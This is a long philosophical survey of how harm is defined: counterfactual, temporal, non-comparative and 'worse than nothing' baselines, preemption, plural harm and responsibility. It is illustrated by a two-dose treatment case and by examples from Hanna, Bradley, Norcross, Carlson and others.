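# Preventable harm, counterfactual comparison and moral responsibility in sequences of actions

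## Harm, permissibility and responsibility: the basic ideas and a two-step example

To harm someone is, roughly, to make that person worse off. Much of ethics, law and medicine relies on this idea. *Some Acts Really Harm*, which defends the usual way of defining harm, cites the maxim taught to medical students, "first, do no harm", and John Stuart Mill's 1859 argument that society may rightly use power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others. The definition is harder than it looks because it must specify what the person is worse off than. The comparison could be with how the person was before, how they would have been if the agent had done nothing, or how they would have been if the agent had done as well as possible. The state of affairs we compare with the actual outcome, to decide whether there was harm and how much, is the reference state, or baseline.

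The choice of baseline matters most when an agent acts in several steps. Someone who starts a course of action and then abandons it can leave another person worse off than if they had finished or never started. This is preventable harm, meaning a bad outcome that the agent could have avoided by acting differently. Moral philosophers disagree about whether to fault the agent in such a case for starting or for stopping.

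### Three questions about an act

We can ask whether an act harmed someone, whether it was permissible (morally allowed), and whether the agent is responsible for the result and perhaps to blame for it. People often use their answer to one of these questions to answer another. In *Harm*, Hanna (2015) describes a tendency to "moralize" harm, which means that we more readily call an act harmful if we think it was wrong or the motive was bad. Hanna and Ben Bradley, another philosopher who works on the definition of harm, both regard this as a mistake. Bradley points out that a boulder that falls on someone harms that person in just the way it would have if someone had pushed it, although nobody did anything wrong. Justified lethal force in self-defence is permissible even though it harms the attacker. Wrongdoing without harm also seems possible, since a stranger who naps in an empty house violates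 the owner's rights but may leave the owner no worse off.

Harm can be *pro tanto*, meaning harm in one respect, or overall. *More Problems for the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm and Benefit* (Carlson 2018) gives an example in which you save my life but break my leg in the process. The broken leg is a *pro tanto* harm, but overall you have probably benefited me. Most of the dispute over baselines concerns overall harm, and in what follows "harm" without qualification means overall harm.

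An act can be permissible and still reflect badly on the person who does it. Gibbard, in *Shoulds and Shouldn'ts*, imagines a tyrant who spares an innocent man from torture solely for the good publicity. The tyrant does what morality demands, but his reason has nothing to do with why morality demands it. Philosophers disagree about whether an agent's reasons can ever determine whether an act is permissible. For example, a tactical bombing raid and a terrorist campaign may kill the same number of noncombatants. Scanlon (2008), in *Moral Dimensions*, holds that the appeal of explaining the moral difference between them by the attackers' aims is illusory.

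Responsibility is a separate question, and the word has several senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* distinguishes the sense that concerns praise and blame from having an obligation ("we have a responsibility to help") and from merely causing something. Someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect has caused it, but their ignorance puts their blameworthiness in doubt. A young child can likewise cause an outcome without having the capacities that moral responsibility requires. Philosophers draw a related distinction between justifications, which show that an act was not wrong, and excuses. An excuse does not make the act right but, according to *What Is an Excuse?* (2018), signals considerations of fairness that limit how far blame is an appropriate response.

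### The two-dose case

A simple medical example helps separate the three questions and compare the competing baselines. An ill patient has a well-being of 8, where higher is better, which will fall to 6 without treatment. A carer can give one dose of a drug and, some time later, a second. Both doses together cure the patient and raise their well-being to 10. The first dose alone injures the patient without curing the illness, and their well-being falls to 2.

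The carer gives the first dose and stops, and would stop there in any situation in which the carer gave the first dose. The carer is nevertheless able to give the second dose. The outcome figures measure how well off the patient is at the end, so they don't include discomfort between the doses.

The example doesn't specify why the carer stops. If the label on the bottle wrongly described a single dose as the full treatment, and the carer had no reason to doubt it, the carer is much like the person at the switch, who causes the injury but has a good claim to escape blame. If another patient would have died without the remaining dose, the carer can offer a justification for stopping, whether or not it succeeds. A carer who simply lost interest has neither an excuse nor a justification. The patient ends at 2 in every version, and if Hanna and Bradley are right, the harm is the same too. Only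 the answers about permissibility and responsibility change.

### What would have happened otherwise

To say how much harm the carer did, we usually have to say what would have happened if the carer had acted differently. Such claims are called counterfactuals. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses a stock example from the philosopher David Lewis, "if kangaroos had no tails, they would topple over". Observing actual kangaroos can't directly settle whether this is true, since they all have tails. We have to consider a situation in which kangaroos have no tails and ask what else would be true in it.

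But many situations differ in that respect, and most of them are irrelevant. When we consider what would have happened if a glass had dropped, we ignore the possibility that bubble wrap suddenly appears around it or that a wizard makes it indestructible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) gives this example and sets out the analysis that Lewis and Robert Stalnaker made standard in philosophy. A possible world is a complete way that things might have gone. In the simplest form of the analysis, "if A had been the case, C would have been the case" is true when C holds in all the closest worlds in which A holds, meaning those that differ least from our own.

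"Differ least" needs a precise definition. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) discusses an objection by Kit Fine. It seems true that if Nixon had pressed the button, there would have been a nuclear holocaust. Yet a world in which he presses it and a wiring fault prevents the war is far more like ours than a devastated world is. If closeness were just overall resemblance, the claim would be false. Lewis replied in 1979 by ranking the criteria for closeness. Avoiding large violations of the laws of nature matters most, followed by matching our history exactly for as long as possible, and then avoiding small violations such as the wiring fault. Resemblance in particular facts after the histories diverge counts for little or nothing. For everyday purposes, this means keeping history as it was until just before the act, changing the act with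 as little disturbance as possible, and letting events run on from there.

To apply the recipe to the patient, we keep everything fixed up to the first dose and then remove that dose. The illness follows its course and the patient ends at 6. If instead the first dose is given and we change the carer's later conduct so that the second dose follows, the patient ends at 10. Both counterfactuals are true, but they supply different baselines, so the claim that the patient "would otherwise have been better off" doesn't specify by how much. Ordinary counterfactuals are loose in the same way. W. V. Quine observed that we may say that Caesar, in command in the Korean War, would have used the atom bomb or that he would have used catapults, depending on whether we are discussing his ruthlessness or his weapons.

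Adding a detail to the "if" part of a counterfactual can reverse its conclusion, which complicates reasoning about a series of acts. If I had struck this match, it would have lit, but if I had struck it in a room without oxygen, it would not have. Similarly, two things are true of the carer before any treatment. If the carer were to give the first dose, the patient would end at 2. If the carer were to give the first dose and then the second, the patient would end at 10. These claims are consistent. The closest world in which the carer gives the first dose is one in which the carer then stops, because that is how this carer behaves, and worlds in which the carer gives both doses are more distant.

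### Steps and plans

A plan is a sequence of actions that can be carried out from a given starting point and that ends in a state meeting some goal. *Moral Permissibility of Action Plans*, a study by Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel of ethical rules for automated planning systems, defines a plan similarly and argues briefly against judging actions one at a time. A rule against any action that lowers the total good would forbid a temporary loss even when the loss is a necessary step towards a much larger gain. Judging the plan as a whole can allow that loss.

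The first dose is an investment of this sort. Taken alone, it lowers the patient's outcome from 6 to 2. A carer who followed the rule "take no step that by itself leaves the patient worse off than skipping it" would therefore never give it, and the patient would end at 6 even though a cure was available. This step-by-step rule conflicts with the whole-plan view only over the first dose. Once the patient has had it, the second dose raises the outcome from 2 to 10, so both favour giving it.

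Judging whole plans, however, can lead us to approve of an act that will in fact lead to the worst of the three outcomes. Giving both doses is plainly the best plan available, and one may be inclined to approve of the first dose because it belongs to that plan, but this carer will not give the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) opens with a case with the same structure, from Michael Zimmerman. You are invited to an ex-partner's wedding. The best thing would be to accept and be pleasant, and the next best to decline. If you accept, however, you will freely decide to get drunk and ruin the day for everyone. Whether you should accept depends on whether your obligations follow from what you could do later or from what you would do, and so does whether the carer should give the first dose.

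### Three measures of one outcome

A second dose can only follow a first, so the carer has three possible courses of action. The table compares the outcome of each with the patient's initial condition, the result of doing nothing and the best result available.

| Course of action | Final well-being | Against the start (8) | Against doing nothing (6) | Against the best course (10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
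| Both doses | 10 | +2 | +4 | 0 |
| No dose | 6 | −2 | 0 | −4 |
| First dose only (what happens) | 2 | −6 | −4 | −8 |

The carer's actual course leaves the patient 6 worse off than at the start, 4 worse off than under inaction, and 8 worse off than under the best available course. The three courses rank in the same order in every column, because each column subtracts a fixed number from the final figure, but the point at which harm begins differs between columns. A carer who gave nothing, for example, would leave the patient 2 below the starting level, equal to inaction, and 4 below the best available course.

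Each gap has had defenders. According to Rabenberg's *Harm*, Judith Jarvis Thomson once held, and later gave up, a version of the historical view of harm, which compares a person's condition across time. The gap of 4 comes from the counterfactual comparative account, when the event in question is the giving of the first dose. On this account, an event harms someone if and only if they would have been better off had it not occurred. *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm* (2025) describes it as currently the most popular view. The rival account in that paper's title compares the outcome with what would have happened had the agent done nothing to the person. It also yields 4, because this carer would have done nothing had they not given the first dose. The gap of 8 comes from what Carlson calls the Maximizing Account, on which an action harms someone whenever the agent had an alternative that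 would have left that person better off.

Another view is that no single gap is *the* harm. Alastair Norcross argues that an act is better or worse for someone only relative to a particular alternative, and that the context of the conversation determines which alternative is appropriate. On this view, giving only the first dose is 4 worse for the patient than giving nothing and 8 worse than giving both doses, and neither comparison is more fundamental. The gap of 6 is irrelevant because it compares the outcome with the patient's earlier condition, not with another act open to the carer. *Some Acts Really Harm* maintains, against Norcross, that some acts are harmful without any such qualification.

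### Kinds of evidence

The main theories of harm and responsibility disagree about which gap matters for which of the three questions. Much of the evidence consists of verdicts on cases. A philosopher describes a situation, notes what a theory implies about it, and checks whether the implication is believable. A single clear case can refute a general definition, since a definition is supposed to hold everywhere. But the verdicts may be unreliable, and if Hanna is right about moralizing, some of them are reactions to wrongdoing rather than judgments about harm. Bradley found so many counterexamples to the existing accounts that he proposed letting the notion of harm "go the way of phlogiston". *A Simple Analysis of Harm* quotes this remark and then proposes another account.

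A proof can show what follows from an exactly stated definition. Lindner and colleagues compare two rules for plans. Under the stricter rule, a plan is permissible only if no other available plan would have avoided any of the bad facts in its final state. Under the weaker rule, the only alternatives that count are versions of the same plan with some actions skipped. Any plan that passes the stricter rule also passes the weaker one, because those versions are among the available plans. This follows without any appeal to intuition, but it gives no reason to adopt either rule.

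In a simulation, a programmer builds a baseline into the rule that rewards or penalises an artificial agent, then watches what the agent does over many steps. This can reveal consequences of the baseline that no one noticed on paper, but only in the environments the programmer thought to build.

Experiments can show how people reason and judge, but not whether their judgments are correct. Ruth Byrne, in work that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, presents evidence that people who use certain counterfactual thoughts about a past event to make plans do better in similar situations afterwards. Those who dwell on how things could have been worse, or who do not think about alternatives at all, show no improvement. People evidently learn from their actions partly by comparing what happened with what might have happened. Experiments can also vary one feature of a story at a time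 and measure whether judgments of harm, wrongness and blame change together. This tests moralizing more directly than one philosopher's reaction to an example does.

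## What harm is measured against

The counterfactual comparative account produced the gap of 4 in the two-dose case. Carlson makes the definition more precise by comparing how well off the person would have been "on balance", and adds that an event benefits someone if and only if she would have been on balance worse off without it. The natural measure of the harm or benefit is the difference between her actual well-being and what it would have been without the event.

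### The counterfactual comparison

The words "on balance" allow for events that do someone both good and ill. Hanna determines overall harm by weighing the bad against the good. The bad includes whatever is bad for the person in the event itself, the bad things it causes and the good things it prevents. Goods in the event itself, goods it causes and bad things it prevents count on the other side. A harm in one respect still matters when the event benefits the person overall. The invasiveness of life-saving surgery, for example, gives doctors a reason to look for a gentler treatment that works as well. Similarly, the first dose injures the patient whatever happens next, but if the second dose follows, the first is part of the cure and benefits the patient overall.

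A major attraction of the account is that it explains why death can be a harm. Suppose someone dies in an accident tomorrow and would otherwise have had many good years. Her life as a whole contains less well-being than it would have, so her death harms her. If the remaining years would have been mostly miserable, her death would benefit her. Matthew Hanser objects that the dead have no level of well-being, not even a neutral one, so comparative accounts have nothing to compare. Northcott (2015), in *Harm and Causation*, answers that being dead has a value of zero, and points out that we say some people would be "better off dead". Carlson's formulation can avoid the question by comparing whole lives, since even a short life has a total amount of well-being.

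Carlson nevertheless rejects the account, because what it implies about harm can conflict with our reasons for acting. In his example, you can throw a dart at board 1, which pays $1,000, or board 2, which pays $100. A thin ring around board 1 pays $1,200, but you aren't skilled enough to hit it at will. If you hit board 1, the closest alternative is a slightly different throw that lands in the ring, so the account implies that hitting board 1 would harm you. If you hit board 2, the closest alternative is a throw that misses everything, so the account implies that hitting board 2 would benefit you. Yet you have no reason to aim for board 2.

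The Maximizing Account, which produced the gap of 8, avoids this result by comparing each action with the best one available to the agent. You can't choose to hit the ring, so hitting board 1 is the best you can do. But if you give a stranger $1,000 when you could have given $2,000, the account implies that you harmed them. Carlson finds this hard to believe. The account also departs from the original idea that harming someone means making a difference for the worse.

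### Worse off than before, or simply badly off

On the temporal account, a person suffers harm when they become worse off than they were before. This fits how we usually think of injuries, and it doesn't require us to work out what would have happened otherwise. It goes wrong when someone slows a decline. Norcross imagines a doctor who gives a terminally ill patient the best available treatment, which causes suffering, but less than the illness would have caused. The patient ends up worse off than before, although the doctor has clearly benefited them, as *Some Acts Really Harm* agrees. The account can also miss harms. In a case Northcott discusses, someone prevents a surgeon from curing your blindness. They have harmed you, even though your sight is no worse than it was before.

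Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, keeps the person's earlier condition as the baseline and adds a causal requirement. On this account, an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off than before. A carer who gives no treatment then need not count as harming the patient, even though the patient falls from 8 to 6, because we can attribute the fall to the illness. If the carer gives one dose, the patient falls by 6, but the illness alone would have caused a fall of 2, and it isn't obvious how much of the fall the dose caused. The definition doesn't settle this, because Zhou relies on common-sense causal judgments rather than a particular theory of causation.

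The blind patient remains a difficulty for any view on which harm requires a decline. Unruh (2022), in *A Hybrid Account of Harm*, argues that the temporal account is more plausible than the counterfactual one but can't classify every harm correctly by itself. Unruh therefore combines it with a non-comparative account, on which being badly off is a harm. Blindness can then count as a harm because it is a bad state to be in.

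Seana Shiffrin defends a non-comparative account without the temporal addition. As Hanna reports it, one of her objections to the counterfactual account is that our reasons not to harm people seem stronger than our reasons to benefit them, other things being equal. The counterfactual account places harms and benefits on a single scale and doesn't explain why harms should matter more. If harm is a bad state, not just a lower position on the scale, the asymmetry is less surprising. Hanna replies that a definition of harm needn't explain the asymmetry by itself. We may also need theories of well-being, desert and rights to say how much a given harm matters.

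Two of Hanser's examples suggest that being in a bad state is neither sufficient nor necessary for having been harmed. In the first, two people have equally dim vision, one because of an accident and the other because a surgeon partly cured their blindness. Only the accident victim seems to have suffered a harm. In the second, an injury harms a Nobel prize winner by reducing an exceptional mind to a very good one, which is hardly a bad state. In the two-dose case, a non-comparative account would need a threshold below which the patient counts as badly off. If the threshold were 3, the first dose would leave the patient in a harmful state and the untreated illness would not. That judgment would not depend on the figures 4, 6 and 8.

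### Worse off than if the agent had done nothing

In *The Worse Than Nothing Account of Harm and the Preemption Problem*, Immerman defends an account of harm that always takes doing nothing as the baseline. Immerman's main concern is preemption, in which one cause brings about a bad outcome that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. But the account also helps with cases where one benefit takes the place of a greater one. Suppose you cheer up a sad friend with kind words, but would otherwise have taken her out for a meal and made her happier still. The counterfactual account implies that your kind words harmed her. Immerman compares them with doing nothing, which would have left her sad, and concludes that they did not harm her.

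On this account, the carer does the whole harm of 4 by starting the treatment. Stopping does no harm, because stopping is doing nothing, and doing nothing is the baseline. Anyone who thinks that stopping was itself harmful, given that the second dose would still have cured the patient, needs a different baseline, at least for that step.

In *The Worse than Nothing Account of Harm*, Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg object to Immerman's account using a case of simultaneous acts. Alexander kicks Brian hard while singing him a song. The song gives Brian some pleasure, but not enough to make up for the pain, and Alexander would have kicked him even without singing. If Alexander had done nothing to Brian, Brian would not have been kicked and would have been better off. Immerman's account therefore implies that the singing harmed Brian, which is absurd.

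One repair is to apply the test to everything Alexander does to Brian, taken together. The combined effect is harmful, but this version of the test no longer identifies which act did the harm. Another repair compares what would have happened if the agent had done only the act in question with what would have happened if they had done nothing. Johansson and Risberg object with a case of two chemicals that cause enormous pleasure together but enormous pain separately. On this account, someone who injects both at once performs two harmful acts, although the recipient feels only pleasure.

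The same repair fails in the two-dose case if the carer completes the treatment. The first dose alone would have left the patient at 2, and doing nothing would have left them at 6. The repaired account therefore implies that the first dose does a harm of 4 to a patient who ends up cured.

### Causes and contrasts

According to causal accounts, an event harms a person if and only if it causes them to be worse off. In Zhou's version, "worse off" means worse off than the person was before. Judith Jarvis Thomson's version leaves causation to intuition, so she can follow our ordinary causal judgments even where they conflict with a simple counterfactual test. Northcott thinks this advantage isn't enough, because if we take causation as given, we can't explain why counterfactuals are relevant to harm.

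Northcott's contrastive alternative builds the comparison into the causal claim. A person is harmed when one event rather than another causes one result rather than another, and the actual result leaves them worse off than the alternative result would have. Socrates seems to have been harmed by sipping hemlock rather than wine, but not by sipping hemlock rather than guzzling it. Thomas Bontly's 2016 account of harm also combines causes with counterfactuals, and Carlson considers it open to some of the same objections as the simple counterfactual view.

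The contrastive form suits the two-dose case well because it keeps the gaps of 4 and 8 as separate claims. It can also separate the claims about a carer who gives nothing. Giving no doses rather than one benefits the patient by 4, while giving none rather than two harms them by 4. These claims are consistent because each uses a different baseline.

But a rule against harming people seems to need something more definite. Bradley objects that almost anything an agent does will be worse for someone than one alternative and better than another. Giving no dose, for example, is both a harm and a benefit. If agents harm and benefit people whatever they do, nobody can obey a prohibition on harm. The contrastivist can reply that we should prohibit only harm relative to certain alternatives, but then the choice of alternatives determines which acts are prohibited.

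### Whether conversation sets the baseline

Norcross (2025), in *Harm, Context, Blame, and Significance*, holds that the context of a conversation helps determine the appropriate alternative for judging whether an act harmed someone. In his example, his father's will leaves him half the estate, but he would have inherited all of it if there had been no will. In a conversation about his plans for investing the whole estate, it may be true to say that the will harmed him. If the conversation is instead about how badly he has treated his father and how little he deserves, it may be true to say that the will benefited him.

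In *From Contextualism to Contrastivism in Moral Theory*, Sinnott-Armstrong doubts that context can determine which alternative harm is measured against, because both the context and the appropriate alternative are hard to specify. He would keep the contrasts between alternatives without appealing to which one is appropriate.

Ben Eggleston's *Some Acts Really Harm* defends the standard view by considering three readings of "if the act had not been performed" that Norcross had distinguished: the agent is inactive, is absent, or does whatever they do in the closest possible world. Eggleston defends the first two but agrees that the third is a mistake, because it makes harm depend too much on the agent's character. The more malevolent someone is, the more likely they would otherwise have done something worse, and so the more easily their bad acts count as benefits.

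The dispute centres on a machine with a hundred buttons. If nobody presses a button, a victim will suffer agony. Button 99 reduces the agony slightly, lower-numbered buttons reduce it further, and button 0 prevents it altogether. The agent presses 99. Norcross says this plainly harms the victim, who needn't have suffered at all. Eggleston says it benefits the victim a little and reflects terribly on the agent.

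To support this verdict, Eggleston reverses the case. A man will enjoy extreme pleasure if nobody presses a button, and button 99 takes away a little of it. It seems more natural to say that an agent who presses 99 harms him slightly than that she benefits him. But if Norcross's reasoning about the original machine were sound, similar reasoning would show that she benefits him, because she could have pressed 0 and left him with no pleasure. The reversal is a good argument against measuring harm by how far the outcome is from that of the best or worst button.

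Norcross replies that even if pressing 99 does benefit the victim, this makes the choice no better, so the concept of harm adds nothing to our moral assessment of it. He also shows that the inactive and absent readings can conflict. Suppose a bystander would have taken over the machine and pressed 0 if the agent had never arrived. Pressing 99 is then a benefit compared with the agent's inactivity, but a serious harm compared with the agent's absence. At most one of these readings can be the standard account, and Eggleston doesn't choose between them.

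The carer's case can produce the same conflict. If the carer had been present but inactive, the patient would have ended at 6. If the carer had been away and a colleague had taken the shift and given both doses, the patient would have ended at 10.

### Adding harms across steps

The comparisons so far have mostly concerned one act at a time. On the counterfactual account, giving the first dose harms the patient by 4. Withholding the second dose harms them by 8, because they would have ended at 10 with it. These harms sum to 12, but the best and worst outcomes are only 8 apart, so the patient could not have lost 12.

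Both figures are calculated correctly, but each compares the same final level of 2 with a different alternative, so their sum counts part of the loss twice. The same double counting occurs when benefits are added. If a more reliable carer gives both doses, the first dose benefits the patient by 4 and the second by 8, yet the whole treatment leaves the patient only 4 better off than no treatment.

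Parfit (1984), in *Five mistakes in moral mathematics*, warns against a related assumption about groups, the "share-of-the-total" view, on which each participant in a joint effort gets credit for a fixed fraction of the result. He argues that we should instead look at the difference each act makes. On this approach, as the blog post *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* explains, if three people each do something without which three others would have died, each gets full credit for saving three lives, although together they saved only three. A single agent's successive steps can overlap in the same way.

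We can make the harms add up by choosing one quantity and recording how much each step lowers it. The table does this for two quantities.

| Point in the story | Best result still available | Result if the carer does nothing more |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first dose | 10 | 6 |
| After the first dose | 10 | 2 |
| After the carer stops | 2 | 2 |

If harm is measured as a drop in the best result still available, the first dose does the patient no harm and stopping does 8 units of harm. If it is measured as a drop in the result the patient would get if the carer did nothing more, the first dose does 4 units of harm and stopping does none. Both measures are sensible, but they assign the harm to different steps.

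Each method also has an awkward consequence. Under the first, no step ever benefits anyone, because an agent's own choices can use up good options but can't create better ones than were available at the start. Under the second, the first dose is a harm of 4 even when the carer goes on to complete the cure, which is the same result that made the repaired version of Immerman's account fail.

Harms can also disappear when we combine acts. In *The Impure Non-Identity Problem*, Tomlin (2022) imagines an officer who orders 2,000 soldiers to lay one landmine each. Years later, each mine will injure a child. If the soldiers lay 1,000 mines or more, local families will move away and have different children from those they would otherwise have had. Each soldier harms a child, who would have existed uninjured without that soldier's mine. But if the children's lives are worth living, the order makes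 none of them worse off, because without it they would not have existed.

Tomlin suggests that whether to judge the acts separately or together may depend partly on how they are justified. If each act does some good by itself, we should weigh its harms separately. If the acts do good only when all are done, it is more plausible to weigh their harms together. The two doses are the second kind of case, since the first is worth giving only if the second follows.

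If we treat what the carer did, giving one dose and no more, as a single plan, the patient would have been better off if the carer had not carried it out. But the carer could have failed to carry it out in two ways. The harm is 4 if the carer would have done nothing, and 8 if the carer would have given the second dose as well. Lewis's criteria arguably favour the second alternative, because it matches the actual history for longer.

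Whether the plan of giving nothing harms the patient at all depends on the alternative we compare it with. The carer didn't follow this plan, and Carlson points out that we have to be careful when assessing events that never happened. To find out whether escaping from a labour camp would benefit you, we should compare escaping with staying in the camp, not with your actual life outside it. So we imagine that the carer gives nothing and ask what they would have done otherwise. This carer would have given the first dose and stopped, leaving the patient at 2, so giving nothing counts as a benefit of 4, but only because the carer is someone who abandons treatments. Compared with giving both doses, giving nothing is a harm of 4, and compared with inaction it is neither a harm nor a benefit.

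## Backup causes, omissions and chance: objections to counterfactual harm

As the case of the carer who abandons treatments shows, a counterfactual comparison can depend heavily on conduct that never takes place. The comparison is most problematic when something else would have caused the same loss. In Bradley's example, Batman dies of a heart attack a moment before his body is hit by a flaming cannonball that would have killed him. The heart attack seems to have harmed him, but he would have been no better off without it, so the counterfactual account implies that it did him no harm.

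This is a case of preemption, because the heart attack takes effect before the backup cause can. In cases of overdetermination, both causes operate at once. Hanna imagines two bullets that hit someone at the same instant, each enough to kill. The victim would still have died if only one had been fired, so on the counterfactual account neither shot harms them, although they would have lived if nobody had fired.

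### Preemption, and whether to give up on harm

Hanna accepts that the heart attack was not a harm overall. It was still a *pro tanto* harm, because it hurt and because it belongs to a group of events that together deprived Batman of the rest of his life. If Batman had known that he was about to die either way, he would have had no reason to care which cause killed him, except that one death might hurt more than the other. On Hanna's view, the heart attack did harm him overall if the cannonball would have killed him less painfully. Bradley grants that this response has some plausibility.

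Bradley thinks the counterfactual account fails in a case from Norcross. Bobby Knight, furious with a philosopher called Phil, chokes him. Knight has been learning to manage his anger, and if he had not used what he learned, he would have torn Phil's limbs off. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the choking benefited Phil. Bradley objects that an agent could then make painful acts beneficial "merely by becoming a rage-filled lunatic". He considers the counterfactual account the best available, so its failure here is part of his case for dropping the concept of harm. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern mention proposals to drop the concept in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, where they introduce a formal definition meant to succeed where the philosophers' definitions fail.

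Some defenders of the account accept what it implies about Knight. David Boonin compares him to a police officer who is about to write you a $25 parking ticket but instead takes four quarters from your unlocked car and feeds the meter. If the officer was never going to leave the car alone, taking the quarters doesn't seem to harm you. Jens Johansson and Olle Risberg reply that the comparison works only if the officer had no third option. Knight had one, since he could have left Phil alone. If the officer could also easily have walked away, even though he wouldn't have, it is much harder to deny that taking your money harmed you.

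Klocksiem's *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm* (2012) relies on context instead. If someone breaks your legs, and a murderer would have killed you had he found you uninjured, our verdict on the leg-breaker depends on whether we have the murderer in mind when we ask what would have happened otherwise. But the story about Knight already specifies what he would have done, so the context is fixed and the implausible verdict remains.

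Hanna's own solution depends on how much control Knight has. If choking Phil is the only way Knight can stop himself from doing something worse, the choking is a benefit, just as it would be if it stopped a third person from doing something worse. If Knight acts freely, he could have refrained from hurting Phil at all, and Hanna thinks we should compare the choking with that. On this account, a free act harms someone if and only if they would have been better off in the closest world where the agent does not freely perform an act of that type. The agent's fundamental intention, which explains both what they did and what they would have done instead, determines the type. Knight's fundamental intention is to hurt Phil, and choking and dismembering are two ways of carrying it out. The comparison therefore excludes both, and because Phil would have been better off without either, the choking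 harms him.

Johansson and Risberg change the motives to produce a counterexample to this account. In their version, Knight chokes Phil so that nobody will ever again give a talk in such an annoying voice. If he had not acted on that aim, he would have torn Phil's arms off to make sure that Phil never wrote another boring paper. Because the two intentions differ, Hanna's revision implies that the choking benefited Phil. It is hard to see why the motive behind an attack that never happened should matter so much to Phil.

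Their second example is a stronger objection to Hanna's revision, because the unrevised account handles it correctly. The Joker shoots Batman to gain control of Gotham City. If he had not shot Batman, he would have tried to befriend him for the same purpose. If he had not wanted control, he would still have shot Batman, to keep up his reputation as a villain. Batman would plainly have been better off without the shooting, but the revision implies that it did not harm him, because the relevant comparison is with a world in which the Joker shoots him for another reason.

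Johansson and Risberg also reject the Maximizing Account as a fallback, since it implies that almost anything you did would harm the countless people you could have helped more. They conclude that theorists should reconsider accounts that are not counterfactual, or only partly so. Their examples don't prove that every repair must fail. But each repair picks out a different world for comparison, and for each one they describe a case in which how well the victim fares in that world seems irrelevant.

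### Harms done by several events together

Neil Feit keeps the counterfactual account for single events and adds plural harm, in which several events together harm someone although none does so alone. *Plural harm: plural problems*, a critique of the idea, compares this to pearls that form a circle together but not individually. On Feit's principle, events together harm a person when they form the smallest group such that the person would have been better off if none of them had occurred. The word "smallest" excludes unrelated events, such as Johansson and Risberg's example of Fred Astaire dancing in the distance.

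This view handles overdetermination well. If neither bullet had struck, the victim would have lived, so the two shots together harm the victim. It also works for Batman, since the cannonball actually hits his body. Knight is harder, because the dismemberment never happens and so can't belong to any group of actual events. Feit instead groups the choking with whatever in Knight's mind would have led to the dismemberment, such as his feelings of rage, and concludes that together they harm Phil.

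Johansson and Risberg answer that the choking is not even part of what harmed Phil, whether or not Knight would have attacked him without the rage. If Knight would not have attacked, the rage alone is the smallest group, and the choking is as irrelevant as Astaire. If he would have attacked anyway, out of some other hostility, then removing both the rage and the choking still leaves the hostility, which could easily have led to something just as bad. We could add the hostility to the group, but then the choking is again unnecessary.

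They also doubt that our ordinary talk of events harming people "together" supports Feit's principle. If Batman dies of two tiny heart attacks, each harmless without the other, it is natural to say the heart attacks harmed him together. But he would have lived if either had not occurred, so on Feit's principle each is a harm by itself and the pair is not a plural harm.

### When the backup is the agent's own later act

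A small change turns the two-dose case into a case of preemption. Suppose the carer gives the first dose at noon and stops, but would otherwise have given it at six in the evening and stopped then. The patient ends at 2 either way. In the original case the first dose did a harm of 4, but here the counterfactual account implies that it does none, because the carer was ready to do the same thing later. A carer with many such opportunities could always cite the next one to argue that the dose did no harm.

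Feit's principle has trouble here for the same reason as with Knight. The evening dose never happens, so it can't form a harmful group with the noon dose. If the carer's standing intention to start treatment explains both doses, that intention is by itself the smallest harmful group, and the noon dose isn't part of it.

Hanna's revision does better if the carer would have acted on the same fundamental intention in the evening. We then compare the noon dose with a world in which the carer never acts on that intention. The patient ends at 6 in that world, so the harm is 4 again. But if the carer gave the dose at noon to relieve the patient and would have given it in the evening only to satisfy a worried relative, the calculated harm is zero. Agents who act over a long period often have different reasons at different times, so the weakness that Johansson and Risberg found is likely to appear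 more often in a sequence than in a single act.

One of Hanna's test cases has this structure. Knight wants to steal Phil's savings and knows he will refrain only if he first kicks Phil, because kicking him will make Knight feel sorry for him. So he kicks Phil. Hanna thinks the kick benefits Phil if Knight cannot now control what he would freely do later, just as it would if it stopped another thief. But if Knight is simply unwilling to refrain unless he gets to kick Phil, Hanna takes his fundamental intention to be to steal from Phil or kick him. The kick is then a harm, because Phil would have been better off if Knight had done neither.

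The verdict depends on which description is right. Hanna suspects that a real difference in fundamental intentions is a sign that the agent lacks control, but that inference seems unwarranted in ordinary cases of changing one's mind. We would also need an independent way to tell when an agent has an either-or intention, because otherwise we could choose the intention to fit the verdict we wanted.

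The underlying issue is whether to hold fixed what the agent would freely do at other times. Thieme (2025), in *Actualism and Joint Harm*, notes that the leading accounts of harm are actualist, meaning that they hold this fixed, and argues that a possibilist account avoids several of the objections.

### Which alternatives are relevant, and why harm matters

A definition of harm could match our intuitions about cases and still fail to explain why harm matters. Hanna responds that if Batman changes his mind about giving Robin a great deal of money, the counterfactual account may imply a large harm, but "large" describes only the size of the loss. It doesn't follow that Batman had a strong moral reason to hand over the money. Bradley and Klocksiem read principles such as Mill's as implying that harm is especially important, but Hanna replies that some harms may not be.

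This reply doesn't help where the account conflicts with a person's reasons to look after herself. Carlson's dartboard example raised that problem, and Carlson, Johansson and Risberg have since developed it. Thieme's *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* discusses a version in which Arya has a painful disease and must take exactly one of three drugs. The red drug would cure her. One of the two blue drugs would leave her with a life not worth living, and the other would leave her even worse off. Arya doesn't know this and likes blue, so she takes the better blue drug. If she hadn't, she would have taken the worse one. The counterfactual account therefore implies that the drug benefits her, even though she had no good reason to take it when a cure was available.

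Thieme thinks the mistake lies in what we compare. We could ask about Arya's taking this particular drug or about her taking a blue drug. The first is better for her than what she would otherwise have done, but the second is worse, because the alternative to taking a blue drug was the cure. So we need to know which set of alternatives is relevant. Thieme answers that a choice raises the question of whether the affected person's life is close enough to the best one available to be worth wanting. It is close enough if, in how well the person fares, it is more similar to the best available life than to the worst. Total well-being over a lifetime matters most to this similarity, but trends, such as a long decline, also count.

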